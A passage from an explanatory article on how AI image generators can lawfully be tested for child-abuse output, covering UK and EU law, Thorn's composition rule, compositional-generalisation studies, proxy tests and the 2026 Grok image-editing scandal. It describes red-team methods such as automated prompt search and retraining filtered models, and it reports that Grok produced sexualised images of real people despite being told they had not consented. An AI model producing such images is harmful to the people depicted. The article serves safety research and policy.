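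The power originally covered only CSA image-generators. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that ministers widened it because companies were "legally blocked" from testing for CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or faced "significant legal risk" if they did. Hanson, the Home Office minister who took the change through the Lords, added in a letter to a fellow peer that the wider power would cover models that give advice on grooming.

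The Act requires only that the Secretary of State has authorised the tester, and it doesn't list who is eligible. The UK government memorandum refers to organisations with "a legitimate need" and says officials in the Home Office or other departments could also be authorised. In the Lords in November 2025, Hanson described the people facing legal jeopardy as AI developers and public safety organisations (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). A university laboratory could presumably apply, but the Act doesn't entitle it to approval.

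Section 112 lists the offences to which a defence may apply. For CSAM in England and Wales, the main ones are:

- making, distributing or showing indecent photographs or pseudo-photographs of children, or possessing them with a view to distribution
- simple possession of those images
- possessing prohibited images of children, a category that includes drawings and other non-photographic pictures
- making, adapting, possessing or supplying a CSA image-generator
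- possessing a "paedophile manual", an offence that another section of the Act extends to guidance on creating CSA images

The last item matters because a red team's record of which prompts worked could count as such guidance. The list also covers obscene publications, extreme pornography and several intimate-image offences, with equivalents for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

The list omits the Act's new offence of possessing realistic pornographic images in which someone appears to be under 16. A photorealistic test output might fall under this offence, which has its own legitimate-reason defence. The list also omits the new offence of making or supplying a generator of fake intimate images. Ministers can amend the list by regulations.

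The Act leaves the conditions almost entirely to regulations, which may set them or let the Secretary of State set them for each authorisation. Regulations may also allow ministers to vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, require testers to pay fees to recover the government's costs, and make breaching a condition an offence punishable only by a fine. The Act does not settle whether a tester who breaches a condition would also lose the defence and so face prosecution for the underlying offence.

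Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but ministers can then authorise individual testers without a vote. The UK government justified this on the grounds that the conditions are technical and authorisations need to be updated quickly. According to Hansard, Hanson promised "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards". Until ministers publish draft regulations, it is impossible to judge whether those safeguards would include, for example, isolated computers, limits on the number of images or independent inspection.

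Sections 111 and 112 have been in force since 29 June 2026, but they only provide a power to create a defence by regulations. No regulations appear to have followed by early December 2026, so testers cannot yet rely on the defence. Despite headlines about Britain legalising such tests, a company that started prompting would still risk prosecution.

### The European Union

EU law lets member states decide much of what testers may do. Directive 2011/93/EU requires states to criminalise producing, possessing and knowingly accessing child pornography, which it defines to include "realistic images" of a child. This requirement covers only conduct "without right", and a recital allows states to provide a defence for material with a medical, scientific or similar purpose. A state could probably use that wording to create a testing exemption, but the directive does not create one itself. A company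 authorised in one member state would still need to check the law in every other state where it stores or reviews outputs.

The European Commission proposed a replacement directive in February 2024. The European Parliament's negotiating position, adopted in June 2025, would add an offence concerning AI systems designed or adapted primarily for child sexual abuse crimes. Such an offence would raise the same difficulty as the British one for anyone who needs a model known to be capable of producing illegal output as a control.

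### Should some people be allowed to test directly?

The UK government argues for authorised testing because developers cannot identify when their safeguards fail, or verify that a fix has worked, without generating the material. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that red teamers are working "with one hand tied behind their backs" against adversaries who accept no such limits.

A direct test could settle some questions that indirect tests can't. One confirmed image would prove the capability, so testers wouldn't have to argue that a model that can produce a lawful stand-in could also produce the real target. Testers could measure Q, the number of attempts an offender would need, for CSAM itself. They could also check whether a service's output filter catches images made by its own model, since a filter trained on older material might miss them.

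Direct tests may be most useful for checking the indirect ones. An authorised laboratory could run both on a few dozen models and publish how often the indirect tests were right. Everyone else could then use the indirect tests with a known error rate. This would take only a handful of authorised testers and would reduce the need for others to generate anything. Nobody could declare a model incapable on this basis, though, because a direct test that finds nothing has the same limits as any other clean test.

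The most obvious objection is that testing creates more abuse material. The amount depends on what the testers want to know. Suppose a model produces CSAM in one of every four attempts. A tester who stops at the first success will need four attempts on average and will make one illegal image. Estimating the success rate to within five percentage points takes about 290 attempts, and roughly 70 of the images would be illegal. Measuring how well a filter works could take many more attempts. A sensible authorisation would therefore set a stopping rule in advance and allow larger experiments only for purposes that justify them.

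The images may also depict real people, since offenders build some models to produce images of known victims. Testing such a model could create new abuse images of someone already harmed by the circulation of old ones. This is a strong reason not to generate images from adapters of this kind, especially if a platform can identify and remove them without doing so.

Test materials could also leak. A stolen list of working prompts or a stolen control model could do even more harm than stolen images, because other people could use it to produce an unlimited number of images. Regulations could require testers to work on isolated machines and destroy what they no longer need, although destroying everything would make the results harder for others to check. Offenders might also pose as testers to exploit the protection. To prevent this, Pfefferkorn proposes limiting immunity to a named company's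 employees and contractors. The British model goes further by requiring permission in advance, which makes impostors easier to exclude but could leave small research groups waiting for approval.

Reviewers would still see the material even if software did much of the sorting, because classifiers are most likely to make mistakes in the ambiguous cases that need human judgement. Conditions on exposure, staffing and psychological support would reduce the harm to reviewers but not remove it.

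Another complaint is that the British defence would permit testing without requiring it. A developer could decline to apply and never learn what its model can do. Companies may even benefit from not knowing, because a hosting platform that learns it holds a CSA image-generator must act promptly or lose its protection, and a platform that never looks is less likely to have to act. Voluntary pledges to test fill some of this gap, but a company can interpret a pledge narrowly or abandon it. Legislators who want testing to happen reliably would need to add a duty to test, at least for the largest developers.

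Most of these objections support strict conditions better than they support a complete ban. The amount of material, the risk of leaks and the exposure of staff all grow with the number of testers and images, so they count much more strongly against a general exemption for the industry than against one for two or three closely supervised laboratories.

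## Inferring a forbidden combination from its lawful parts

Testers who may not ask a model for CSAM can still test separately whether it can depict children and whether it can depict adult sexual content. Ordinary pictures of children are lawful, and adult sexual content is lawful in most places. The nonprofit Thorn uses this approach in a rule of thumb that testers should treat a model as able to depict child sexual abuse if it can depict both a child and a nude adult.

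The rule comes from a footnote in Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), a guide written with the nonprofit All Tech Is Human and companies including Stability AI, Hugging Face and Civitai. The footnote is more guarded than the rule as usually quoted. It offers the two checks as "one option" for red teams that need to stay within the law. If a model readily produces both kinds of picture and is also good at combining things it learned separately, this "may indicate" a high propensity to produce AI-generated CSAM. In Mithani's unqualified version, a model that can make both pictures can make the illegal one.

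The full argument has four premises:

1. The model can depict a child.
2. The model can depict adult nudity or sexual conduct.
3. Models can combine concepts that they learned from separate pictures.
4. Nothing in this model blocks this particular combination.

A tester who applies the short version checks only the first two and takes the others on trust.

### Checking the two parts

One clear picture is enough to show that a model can depict either part. But adult nudity is different from adult sexual content, and a model could learn nudity from paintings even if its training data contained very little sexual conduct. The test in Thorn's footnote is for sexual content, which the guide defines as pornography or explicit sexual acts, while Mithani's version is for a nude adult. Checking for nudity is more cautious because more models will fail, and because CSAM as Thorn defines it need not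 show a child engaged in sexual activity.

Thorn doesn't say how often a model must produce either part to have a "high propensity" for it. Showing that a model can't produce a part is harder than showing that it can, because refusals may come from a filter and repeated failures don't rule out success with other prompts.

### Do diffusion models combine what they learned separately?

Thorn's guide cites *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), in which Okawa, Lubana and colleagues trained diffusion models on 5,000 small pictures of coloured shapes. Each picture showed a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small, which makes eight possible combinations. The training set contained only four: large red circles, and the three combinations that differ from them in one attribute. The models received a code listing the attributes instead of a caption, so ambiguous wording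 could not cause a failure.

The model first learned the combinations in its training data. By about the 20th pass through the data, it could also draw unseen combinations that differed from a training combination by one attribute. Around the 40th pass, it quite suddenly began to draw small blue triangles, which differed from the nearest training combination by two attributes.

Okawa and colleagues explain the jump with a simple formula. Suppose a picture requires n separate abilities, and the model has a chance p of acquiring each one at every training step. The chance that it has all of them after t steps is

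P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

If p is 10 per cent, the model has a 65 per cent chance of having a given ability after ten steps, but only a 28 per cent chance of having all three. After 30 steps, the chances are 96 and 88 per cent. The chance of having all three therefore lags at first, then catches up quickly. If large models behave similarly, long training on both parts would usually be enough for a model to combine them, which favours Thorn's rule.

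The experiment also suggested that a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn some attributes. About ten pictures of large blue circles were enough for it to learn to change colour, but changing shape took more. Okawa and colleagues infer that developers might not have to remove every harmful picture from a training set. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, say it is still an open problem whether partial cleaning can guarantee anything for CSAM. The test with a child wearing glasses gave discouraging results.

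Park and colleagues found the hidden small blue circles in a follow-up to this work. Internal interventions produced the circles reliably from about 6,000 training steps, while plain prompts took about 8,000 in some runs and never worked in others. In a test on celebrity photographs, the researchers excluded women wearing hats from training. After two million steps, prompts still failed to produce such images, but interventions succeeded.

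These experiments used small models and mostly simple pictures. Okawa and colleagues compare their method to studying mice or fruit flies, and warn against applying the results directly to large generators.

### When composition works and when it fails

Later studies have found that composition depends partly on the type of generator. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, trained two types on a set of celebrity faces that included only some combinations of gender, hair colour and smile. A diffusion model generated a convincing unsmiling blond man, a combination absent from its training data. MaskGIT, which builds a picture by choosing pieces from a fixed codebook, produced a badly distorted face.

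Farid and colleagues then changed one design feature at a time, testing mainly on simple shapes. Models that predicted continuous values combined concepts well, even without diffusion, while those that predicted discrete codes did much worse. Results on synthetic video were similar. Thorn's rule is therefore better supported for diffusion models than for generators that predict discrete codes.

Randomly omitting one label in ten during training also caused some unseen combinations to fail. Web captions leave out far more than that, although a larger and more varied dataset may compensate.

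Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, varied the share of possible combinations that a model saw in training. The table gives its accuracy on combinations it had not seen:

| Attributes combined | Attribute scored | 25% seen | 50% seen | 75% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Shape | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Colour and count | Count | 38% | 38% | 97% |
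| Position and shape | Shape | 13% | 55% | 100% |
| Size and shape | Size | 26% | 51% | 72% |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13% | 14% | 10% |

All of these models scored 100 per cent on the combinations they had trained on. They could clearly depict each part, yet their success with new combinations ranged from 10 to 100 per cent. (The bottom row may understate what the models could do, since most of those pictures showed objects that touched and so merged into one.)

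Sethi and colleagues found that adding new combinations of colour and shape raised accuracy even when the total number of pictures stayed the same, while adding more pictures of familiar combinations gave no consistent gain. Large web datasets show people of many ages in many settings, which probably makes composition easier for models trained on them.

*When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) used rendered scenes with several objects. Accuracy on unseen combinations fell as the researchers withheld more of them from training, and larger datasets only partly made up for this. Giving two objects the right colours was easiest, counting was harder, and placing one object correctly relative to another was hardest. When the models had to draw two kinds of object that had never appeared together in training, they often drew only one of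 them.

Depicting a single person mostly means giving several attributes to one figure, which is closer to the combinations that models handle easily. Scenes with several people also require placing them correctly, which models do less well. Legal definitions of CSAM cover both, so a model's weakness at complicated scenes is little evidence that it can't produce CSAM.

Okawa and colleagues found a more relevant failure. In one version of their experiment, every small object in the training set was a triangle. When they asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. Further training on the missing combinations did not fix this reliably, and sometimes overwrote concepts the model had already learned. They also found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw lizards and goldfish in unusual colours, but with pandas it coloured the background or the lighting instead, probably because its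 training images showed pandas only in black and white.

A training set with no CSAM has a similar pattern, because everyone in its sexual content is an adult. A model trained on it might link sexual content to adults, as the shape models linked "small" to "triangle", and draw an adult whatever the prompt says. This is a good reason to doubt that models combine concepts automatically, but not to rely on them failing to do so. The shape models had very few other examples showing that size and shape are independent, whereas a web-scale model is trained on many other kinds of picture in which age varies. Park and colleagues' results with women in hats also show that a model can be capable of a combination even when prompts fail to produce it.

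Together, the experiments suggest that the third premise tends to hold for diffusion models, but nobody can yet predict the exceptions from the parts alone.

### Can a model block just this combination?

A developer might accept the first three premises and reply that it built its model to keep these two concepts apart. Kale and colleagues call this "preventing concept fusion," list it among their open problems, and write that it will need new architectures and training methods. One existing idea is to keep sensitive data in a separate store that the model consults and the developer can cut off, but the developer must then sort sensitive images reliably, and quality may drop on harmless ones.

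The fourth premise is therefore a reasonable default for the model itself, regardless of any filters around it. Developers who say they have removed the ability from a model need to provide separate evidence.

### What each result supports

If a model can depict both parts, a developer has good reason to take precautions. That result doesn't measure how many attempts an offender would need, how realistic the pictures would be, or whether they could resemble a particular child. Testers also can't estimate the success rate for the combination by multiplying the rates for the two parts, because the table shows that perfect scores on the parts were compatible with almost any score on the combination.

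The rule also cannot support all the hosting decisions that Thorn's own guide recommends. The guide separates models that are incapable of producing AI-generated CSAM from three capable groups: those that produce it when explicitly asked, those that produce it inadvertently, and those that someone has optimised for it. Under the guide, platforms should never host the optimised models but may host the other two groups once mitigations are in place. A general-purpose model and an optimised one could give identical results on the two checks.

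The absence of one concept is better evidence that a model cannot produce the combination. Creţu and colleagues point out that removing every example of either concept from the training data also removes any CSAM, which contains both. They cite an earlier model whose developers filtered out all pictures of people and then could not prompt it to generate a person.

Even so, there are several ways for this inference to go wrong:

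- The part may be present but hard to elicit, like the women in hats.
- Models can go slightly beyond their training data. Sethi and colleagues trained a model on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels, and it could still draw circles of 24. If apparent age works similarly, which nobody has shown, a model trained only on adults might still depict someone who looks a little under 18.
- A model may have learned from CSAM directly, in which case it would not need to combine anything.
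- Someone may add the missing part later. Thorn reports that offenders already bring the two parts together after models are released, and Creţu and colleagues found that further training can restore a concept even after perfect filtering.

### A poor ranking but a useful warning

Nearly every general-purpose model that depicts people and adult nudity fails Thorn's test, so the test is poor at ranking such models. The real failure rates are unknown, but suppose that 99 per cent of the models that can produce CSAM fail, and so do 90 per cent of those that can't. The likelihood ratio for a failed test would then be 1.1, so failing would be almost no evidence that a model can produce CSAM. A platform that hosts thousands of models would learn very little about which to examine first, and might start to ignore a warning that appears on almost every file.

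In the rule's defence, a developer choosing training data needs to know only whether a planned mixture is risky, not how it ranks. The developer can apply the rule to the dataset before training anything, which takes little effort compared with retraining a finished model and doesn't require anyone to request an illegal picture. A false alarm may lead to some unnecessary filtering, but a missed warning could put a capable model permanently into circulation.

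Thorn applies this idea in its guide by asking developers of open-weight models to make their best efforts not to train on both depictions of children and adult sexual content. It also says that models built to make people look younger should have no adult sexual content in their training data. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* commits the company to addressing the risk of having both in its datasets. Thorn warned in a review of the first year of such commitments that removing CSAM alone is not enough and that more companies need to address composition.

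Developers have to choose which part to leave out. Creţu and colleagues chose to filter out images of children because "child" is narrower and easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 filtered out images that scored highly for sexual content, but later studies found that the models could still generate some sexual content. Either choice can damage lawful uses, and Thorn acknowledges that heavy filtering may reduce a model's other abilities. A company that makes software for family photographs would probably rather exclude adult content, while one that serves adult artists might prefer to exclude images of children.

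## Tests with adult, clothed or otherwise harmless subjects

Thorn's rule relies on two separate pictures, so it can't show what happens when somebody asks for both parts at once. A tester can get closer by keeping most of the prohibited request and replacing one element with something lawful. This replacement, or proxy, is usually one of three kinds:

- An adult replaces the child. The request stays sexual, or at least revealing, and only the age changes.
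- A clothed child in an ordinary setting replaces the abused one. The age stays the same and the sexual content goes.
- A harmless attribute replaces the sexual one, as in the pictures of children wearing glasses that Creţu and colleagues used. The model still has to combine "child" with something else.

A service fails such a test if it delivers the picture, and passes if it doesn't.

Only the adult test seriously challenges safeguards, because a nudity filter isn't meant to react to a birthday party or a pair of glasses. A failure shows that the model can depict the content and that no safeguard stopped this request about this adult. A pass is harder to interpret. The video company Runway says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it screens sexual content involving minors or adults out of its training data, so a pass there might mean that the model lacks the capability. If a service only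 filters its outputs, the model would fail the same test once someone ran it without the filter.

The clothed-child test shows whether a model can depict children, and most general-purpose models can. It is more useful for services that apply stricter rules to images of minors. A developer can run its age classifier on ordinary pictures of children and count how many it misses. An outsider can only look for indirect signs, such as the service refusing a harmless edit that it makes to pictures of adults. A rule that depends on the classifier fails whenever the classifier misses a child, but correct classification doesn't show how well the rule itself works.

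Safeguards have almost no effect on tests that use a harmless attribute. This suits research on open-weight models, since a researcher can alter the model, generate thousands of images and measure Q without a filter distorting the result. But people of every age wear glasses in ordinary photographs, while lawful sexual content shows only adults, so the harmless combination may be easier for a model than the prohibited one.

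### Limits that still apply

A tester who uses a real adult's photograph needs that person's consent. A lawyer explained in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* that people in Britain who create non-consensual sexualised images can face prosecution. In the United States, the Take It Down Act and similar state laws may apply to images of nudity and explicit acts. Consent should also cover what the service does with the upload and the result, because a chatbot that replies in public would publish the picture immediately.

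A picture of a clothed child can still be unlawful. The test in English law is whether the image is indecent, which doesn't require nudity. A tester who uploads a real child's photograph also gives it to a company whose safeguards are in doubt, so an invented child is a better choice.

Using invented adults avoids the problem of consent, but a generator may still depict people who appear to be minors. In *Systematic Analysis of the Unintentional CSAM-Generation-Potential of Text-to-Image Models*, Göller and Steinebach (2026) studied requests for erotic pictures of adults by generating 400,000 images with six widely used models that people can run on their own computers. Every prompt specified an adult, either by exact age or in general terms, and automated age-estimation tools assessed the results. All six models produced people whom the tools classed as minors. The share reached 36 per cent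 for the worst model, according to *Unabsichtlich KI-generierte Kinder- und Jugendpornografie*, a press release from the researchers' institute, Fraunhofer SIT.

The share of images that were illegal could differ from 36 per cent, because age estimators make errors of several years. Even an unbiased estimator would classify a person who looks exactly 18 as a minor about half the time. Fraunhofer SIT also reports that the generated faces often looked much younger than the bodies, and that apparent age varied with skin tone, so different estimators might disagree about the same picture. An erotic picture also isn't necessarily explicit enough to meet every country's definition of CSAM. Still, 400,000 attempts would produce many illegal images even if only a small fraction of the flagged ones were illegal.

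The study implies that a test on an open-weight model can produce unlawful images even when the tester requests only adult subjects. German law punishes possession of realistic depictions as well as real ones, and a tester who has read the study could hardly claim that the result was unexpected. Fraunhofer SIT suggests that providers could automatically check apparent age before displaying or saving an image, and advises users to delete prohibited output quickly.

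The results also bear on whether adults are a good proxy. The models often drifted towards youthful faces that the prompts had not asked for. They seem to distinguish only loosely between adults and older teenagers, so the ability to depict sexualised adults probably carries over to that age group. The results are much weaker evidence about young children.

### When a safeguard responds to age

A service can allow nude images of adults while blocking nude images of children. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that xAI permits its chatbot Grok to show imaginary adults nude. A tester who gets such an image from Grok has therefore seen permitted behavior, and the result doesn't show whether Grok would block a nude image of a child.

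Tests with adult subjects do not trigger the stricter rules that some services switch to when they suspect a subject is a minor. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which documents a video generator, says that when classifiers detect a possible minor in an uploaded image or video, later generations from that upload face tighter thresholds.

Suppose three services use the same model, which without safeguards would comply with 80 per cent of sexual requests whatever the subject's age (all figures here are invented). The first service has no filter. The second blocks sexual pictures of anyone it recognises as a child, and it recognises 99 per cent of children. The third blocks 99 per cent of all sexual pictures.

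| Service | Adult requests that succeed | Child requests that succeed | Child requests that succeed with safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Age check | 80% | 0.8% | 80% |
| General nudity filter | 0.8% | 0.8% | 80% |

A test with adult subjects gives the first two services the same score, although one is a hundred times more dangerous than the other. It also makes the third service look much safer than the second, even though they protect children equally well. The test gives no information about the last column, which is the one that matters once the weights are public.

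The table is based on the assumption that a nudity filter works equally well for all ages. A filter trained mostly on adult pornography might work less well on images of children, in which case a pass on adult images would understate the risk. It might also miss clothed but sexualised pictures, some of which are illegal when they show a child.

### Grok's image editing in early 2026

The best-known proxy tests followed a scandal that began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X started asking Grok to edit real photographs of women and children by removing clothes or adding sexual poses. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok had made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. X first restricted the feature on 8 January and tightened the restrictions the following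 week.

*Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the research group AI Forensics, examined more than 20,000 images posted by Grok, mostly from the last week of December, and found people in minimal attire in 53 per cent. By 13 and 14 January the share had fallen below 10 per cent, according to the group's *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Grok's own website and app, however, could still produce images of full nudity and sexual acts. A tester who checked only X would have seen a large improvement, part of which might have come from users asking for fewer such pictures.

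*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 2026) tested Grok with photographs of fully clothed reporters. Nine reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, uploaded pictures of themselves and one another and asked Grok to put the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They falsely told it that the subjects had not consented. They did not request full nudity or explicit sex acts, which could have raised legal problems, and Grok produced none.

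The Independent reports that in mid-January Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests, or 82 per cent. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned it that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the pictures to degrade the person. In late January, 29 of 43 requests succeeded, or 67 per cent. Reuters couldn't say whether xAI had changed anything in between. If xAI had changed nothing and the requests were independent, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in ten.

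Of the 24 requests that failed, Grok described only seven as inappropriate. In other cases it returned nothing, gave a generic error, or drew different people who appeared to be AI-generated, so counting all 24 as successes for the safeguards would probably overstate how well they worked.

Reuters also sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which all refused. This comparison makes the result much stronger, because it shows that a mainstream service could pass the test. (Passing it once isn't a guarantee. In later tests on pictures of celebrities, IBTimes UK reports, Gemini rejected one request but generated a problematic image for another.)

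After X had announced measures to stop the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing, a reporter at The Verge tested Grok on photographs of himself. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that Grok readily removed his clothes on the app, on the website (which didn't require an account) and through its chat interface on X. Engadget was unsure whether the restrictions had worked for women, so this isn't a reliable comparison of men and women. But it suggests that a test's result can depend on who is in the photograph, even among adults.

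### Editing and image-to-video

Editing a photograph requires less of a model than generating a picture from text. The photograph already supplies the face, body and apparent age, so the model only has to change the clothing or pose. A model that does this for adults would probably do it for children too, since it doesn't need to have learned much about what children look like. Testing edits of adult photographs is therefore a closer proxy for what the model alone can do than testing text prompts about adults. It may be a worse proxy for the full service, because an age classifier can check the uploaded photograph before generation starts.

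A video generator can turn a photograph that breaks no rule into a sexualized video. *X's Grok AI Tool Still Generates Sexualized Content Despite Promised Restrictions* (Singh, 2026) reports that Guardian journalists used Grok's standalone app to make short videos in which real women strip to bikinis. Checking only the uploaded picture would have revealed little of the problem. Video tests therefore need to score the whole clip, and a tester who uses a harmless adult photograph should record whether the service blocked the upload, the instruction or the finished video.

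Testers should also record whether the feature they are testing was available. When OpenAI launched Sora 2, it restricted uploads of photorealistic people and of any video. A test of video editing at that point would have found nothing, and the result would no longer have applied once the company allowed video uploads.

### What developers' own tests add

Outsiders can usually see only whether a generator returns an image or video, while developers can test the model and its safeguards separately. OpenAI did this for Sora 2 and published results for adult subjects. It ran adversarial prompts through a "helpful-only" version of the model, which complies with requests instead of refusing them, and measured how much of the unsafe output its production safeguards would block. The safeguards blocked 96.04 per cent of adult nudity and sexual content, and 98.40 per cent where the video used a real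 person's likeness.

Testers can't repeat this design for CSAM, because the first step is to make a model produce the unsafe material. The system card gives no score for minors.

Multiplying the error rates of the ordinary filter and the age detector does not reliably estimate how often sexual videos of children would get through. If the filter misses 4 per cent of sexual videos and the detector overlooks one child in 20, the result is 0.2 per cent. This leaves out videos in which the detector does recognise a child, some of which will still get past the tighter threshold. It also assumes that the ordinary filter works as well on children as on adults, and that the same confusing picture won't fool both systems.

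A later evaluation shows why the separation matters. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) covers all prohibited categories together, so it isn't a purely sexual test, but it reports two modes of the same product:

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images that broke the rules before blocking | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Share of those that the safeguards caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
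| Final outputs that were safe | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The standard and thinking modes look the same from outside, but without safeguards the standard mode would produce prohibited images more than three times as often as the thinking mode. OpenAI attributes this difference to training that teaches the thinking mode to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures. This is a change in the model's behaviour and doesn't prove that the model has lost the ability to produce prohibited images.

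OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports separate results for sexual content. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two new models it covers, 89.1 per cent of adversarial prompts were blocked, 10.4 per cent led to a safe picture and 0.52 per cent led to an unsafe picture that a user would have seen. The last figure was 2.07 per cent for the older Images 2.0. These percentages fit a set of 193 prompts in which Sunburst showed one unsafe picture and Images 2.0 showed four. One failure in 193 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.4 per cent on similar prompts, and OpenAI found no significant difference between the models on this measure.

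The card states that its findings apply to a fixed set of prompts. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* reports that outside researchers got explicit images in about 13 per cent of attempts on several OpenAI and Google models, and later found Images 2.5 much easier to get past than its predecessor. The same two models can therefore rank in opposite orders on an adaptive test and a fixed one, even with lawful content. OpenAI says it runs separate evaluations for risks around minors, but the card does not include their results.

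### Do proxy scores track the real target?

In psychology, construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A vocabulary quiz may predict intelligence well in people who grew up with the language but poorly in recent immigrants. Similarly, a test with adult subjects may predict illegal-output capability well for some services and poorly for others if they differ in how they treat age.

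The most convincing evidence would come from an authorised laboratory that ran the proxy alongside a direct CSAM test. If the services that did worst on one also did worst on the other, the proxy would be useful for ranking them. If the proxy score predicted the direct success rate to within a known margin, it could also support a safety threshold. Researchers would also want the two scores to move together when a developer changes a safeguard, since a proxy that ranks current services correctly might still fail to reflect a later fix.

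All of this needs the direct score, which ordinary testers in most countries may not legally collect. Researchers can lawfully gather weaker evidence by checking whether several proxies agree and whether a proxy score reflects more than general image quality. They can also vary an adult subject's apparent age, staying well above 18, and look for a trend. But extrapolating that trend below 18 would miss the sudden change that an age-based rule produces.

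Evidence that a generator can produce illegal output sometimes comes from people's misuse of a public service. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the IWF found people had used Grok's app to generate sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. In January, AI Forensics reported concerns about sexualised images to French authorities after finding material from Grok's image tool that showed suspected minors.

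The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made a rough count using AI-assisted analysis of 20,000 images, sampled from about 4.6 million that Grok had made on X. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sample were sexualised and that 101 of those showed likely children, which scales up to about 23,300 across the full set. "Sexualised" is a much wider category than CSAM, and software judged the ages. AI Forensics' figure of 2 per cent for people who appeared to be 18 or younger isn't comparable, because it includes 18-year-olds and pictures with no sexual content.

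On Grok, then, the adult proxy correctly indicated a failure with children, since the service failed with both in the same weeks. We can't tell from the counts how closely the two failures match. For each sexualised picture of a likely child, the sample contained about 128 of adults. If users asked for adults 128 times as often, Grok granted both kinds of request at the same rate. If they asked only 13 times as often, Grok was blocking around nine in ten of the child requests that it would have granted for an adult. Nobody outside the company knows which ratio is closer, and results from one badly protected service are weak evidence about others.

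Ana-Maria Creţu, who led the glasses study, told CISPA, the German research centre where she works, that the field needs better proxies for illegal capabilities, ones that reflect what adversaries want. An offender may care about realism, age or a particular child's likeness. If a proxy test ignores these, a generator can easily pass or fail it for the wrong reasons.

### Quick alarms, weak assurances

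Proxy tests are most useful for checking a claim that a safeguard works. Ofcom welcomed X's restrictions in January, and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok. Using only nine reporters, their own photographs and 98 requests, Reuters showed that the restrictions had serious gaps. A lawful direct test would have taken far longer, and waiting for victims to come forward would have been worse. A service that passes with children but fails with adults can respond by publishing evidence that its age checks work. Until it does, a failure with adult subjects is a fair reason to investigate.

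The Technology Coalition wants child-safety specialists and lawyers to help decide which risks testers can examine directly and which need a lawful proxy. It also recommends testing in several languages and with multi-step conversations. It accepts that tests can reveal less because of the legal limits.

Passing many of these tests does not prove that a generator cannot produce illegal output. A hundred refusals may come from one nudity filter, a temporary fault, a missing feature or a patch for the kind of subject that journalists had just tested. A company that knows which proxy outsiders use can fix that case and leave similar ones unfixed, whether or not it means to. If an open-weight model passes adult-subject tests only because of a removable filter, the result no longer applies once a user removes the filter.

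## The child-wearing-glasses experiment

Creţu and colleagues ran the most developed proxy experiment on CSAM so far and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. They tested a commonly proposed safety measure, removing pictures of children from the training data so that the model can't depict them. Using glasses as a harmless attribute, they checked whether a model trained on filtered data could still depict a child with an attribute the user chose.

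### Design

The researchers used two collections of captioned web pictures. CC3M has 2.3 million pictures with cleaned-up captions. LAION-Face has 34.3 million, each with a human face that software could detect, and its captions are mostly raw web text. For each collection, the researchers trained one generator on all the pictures and another on those left after an automated filter removed any it classed as showing children. They estimated that the filter caught 94 per cent of the pictures of children in CC3M and 87 per cent in LAION-Face. It missed at least 9,800 in CC3M and about 519,000 in LAION-Face.

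All the models use the Stable Diffusion 1.x architecture, which the team chose because it is popular with offenders. The two models in each pair started from the same random weights and were trained on their data in the same order, so differences between their pictures should come from the filter.

The team trained only the denoising network from scratch. As is usual in the industry, they used a ready-made text encoder and decoder. Nobody had filtered children out of the encoder's training data, so even the filtered models received their prompts through a component that had learned what words about children mean.

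The team then tried several methods an adversary might use. In simple prompting, it used 900 written descriptions of a child wearing glasses. In automated prompting, software searched for descriptions that worked better. The team also trained the filtered models further on ordinary, lawful pictures of children and repeated the simple prompts. It did not select those pictures for glasses, so the model had to combine the restored concept of children with the concept of glasses it already had.

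The team recruited 1,135 people online to rate 2,400 pictures, and collected about five ratings per picture. Raters scored how confident they were that a picture showed a child wearing glasses, on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. Any positive rating counted as a success for the adversary.

### How much harder the filter made it

Q, the number of attempts needed for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, stayed small in every version of the experiment. "Baseline" in the table means the Q of the unfiltered model trained on the same collection.

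| Model and method | Q, CC3M | Q, LAION-Face | Average age of depicted children, CC3M | Average age, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, simple prompts | Baseline | Baseline | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Filtered, simple prompts | 12 | 9 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Filtered, automated prompts | 9 | 7 | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Filtered, then trained on children, simple prompts | Baseline + 1 | Baseline | 11.3 | 9.9 |

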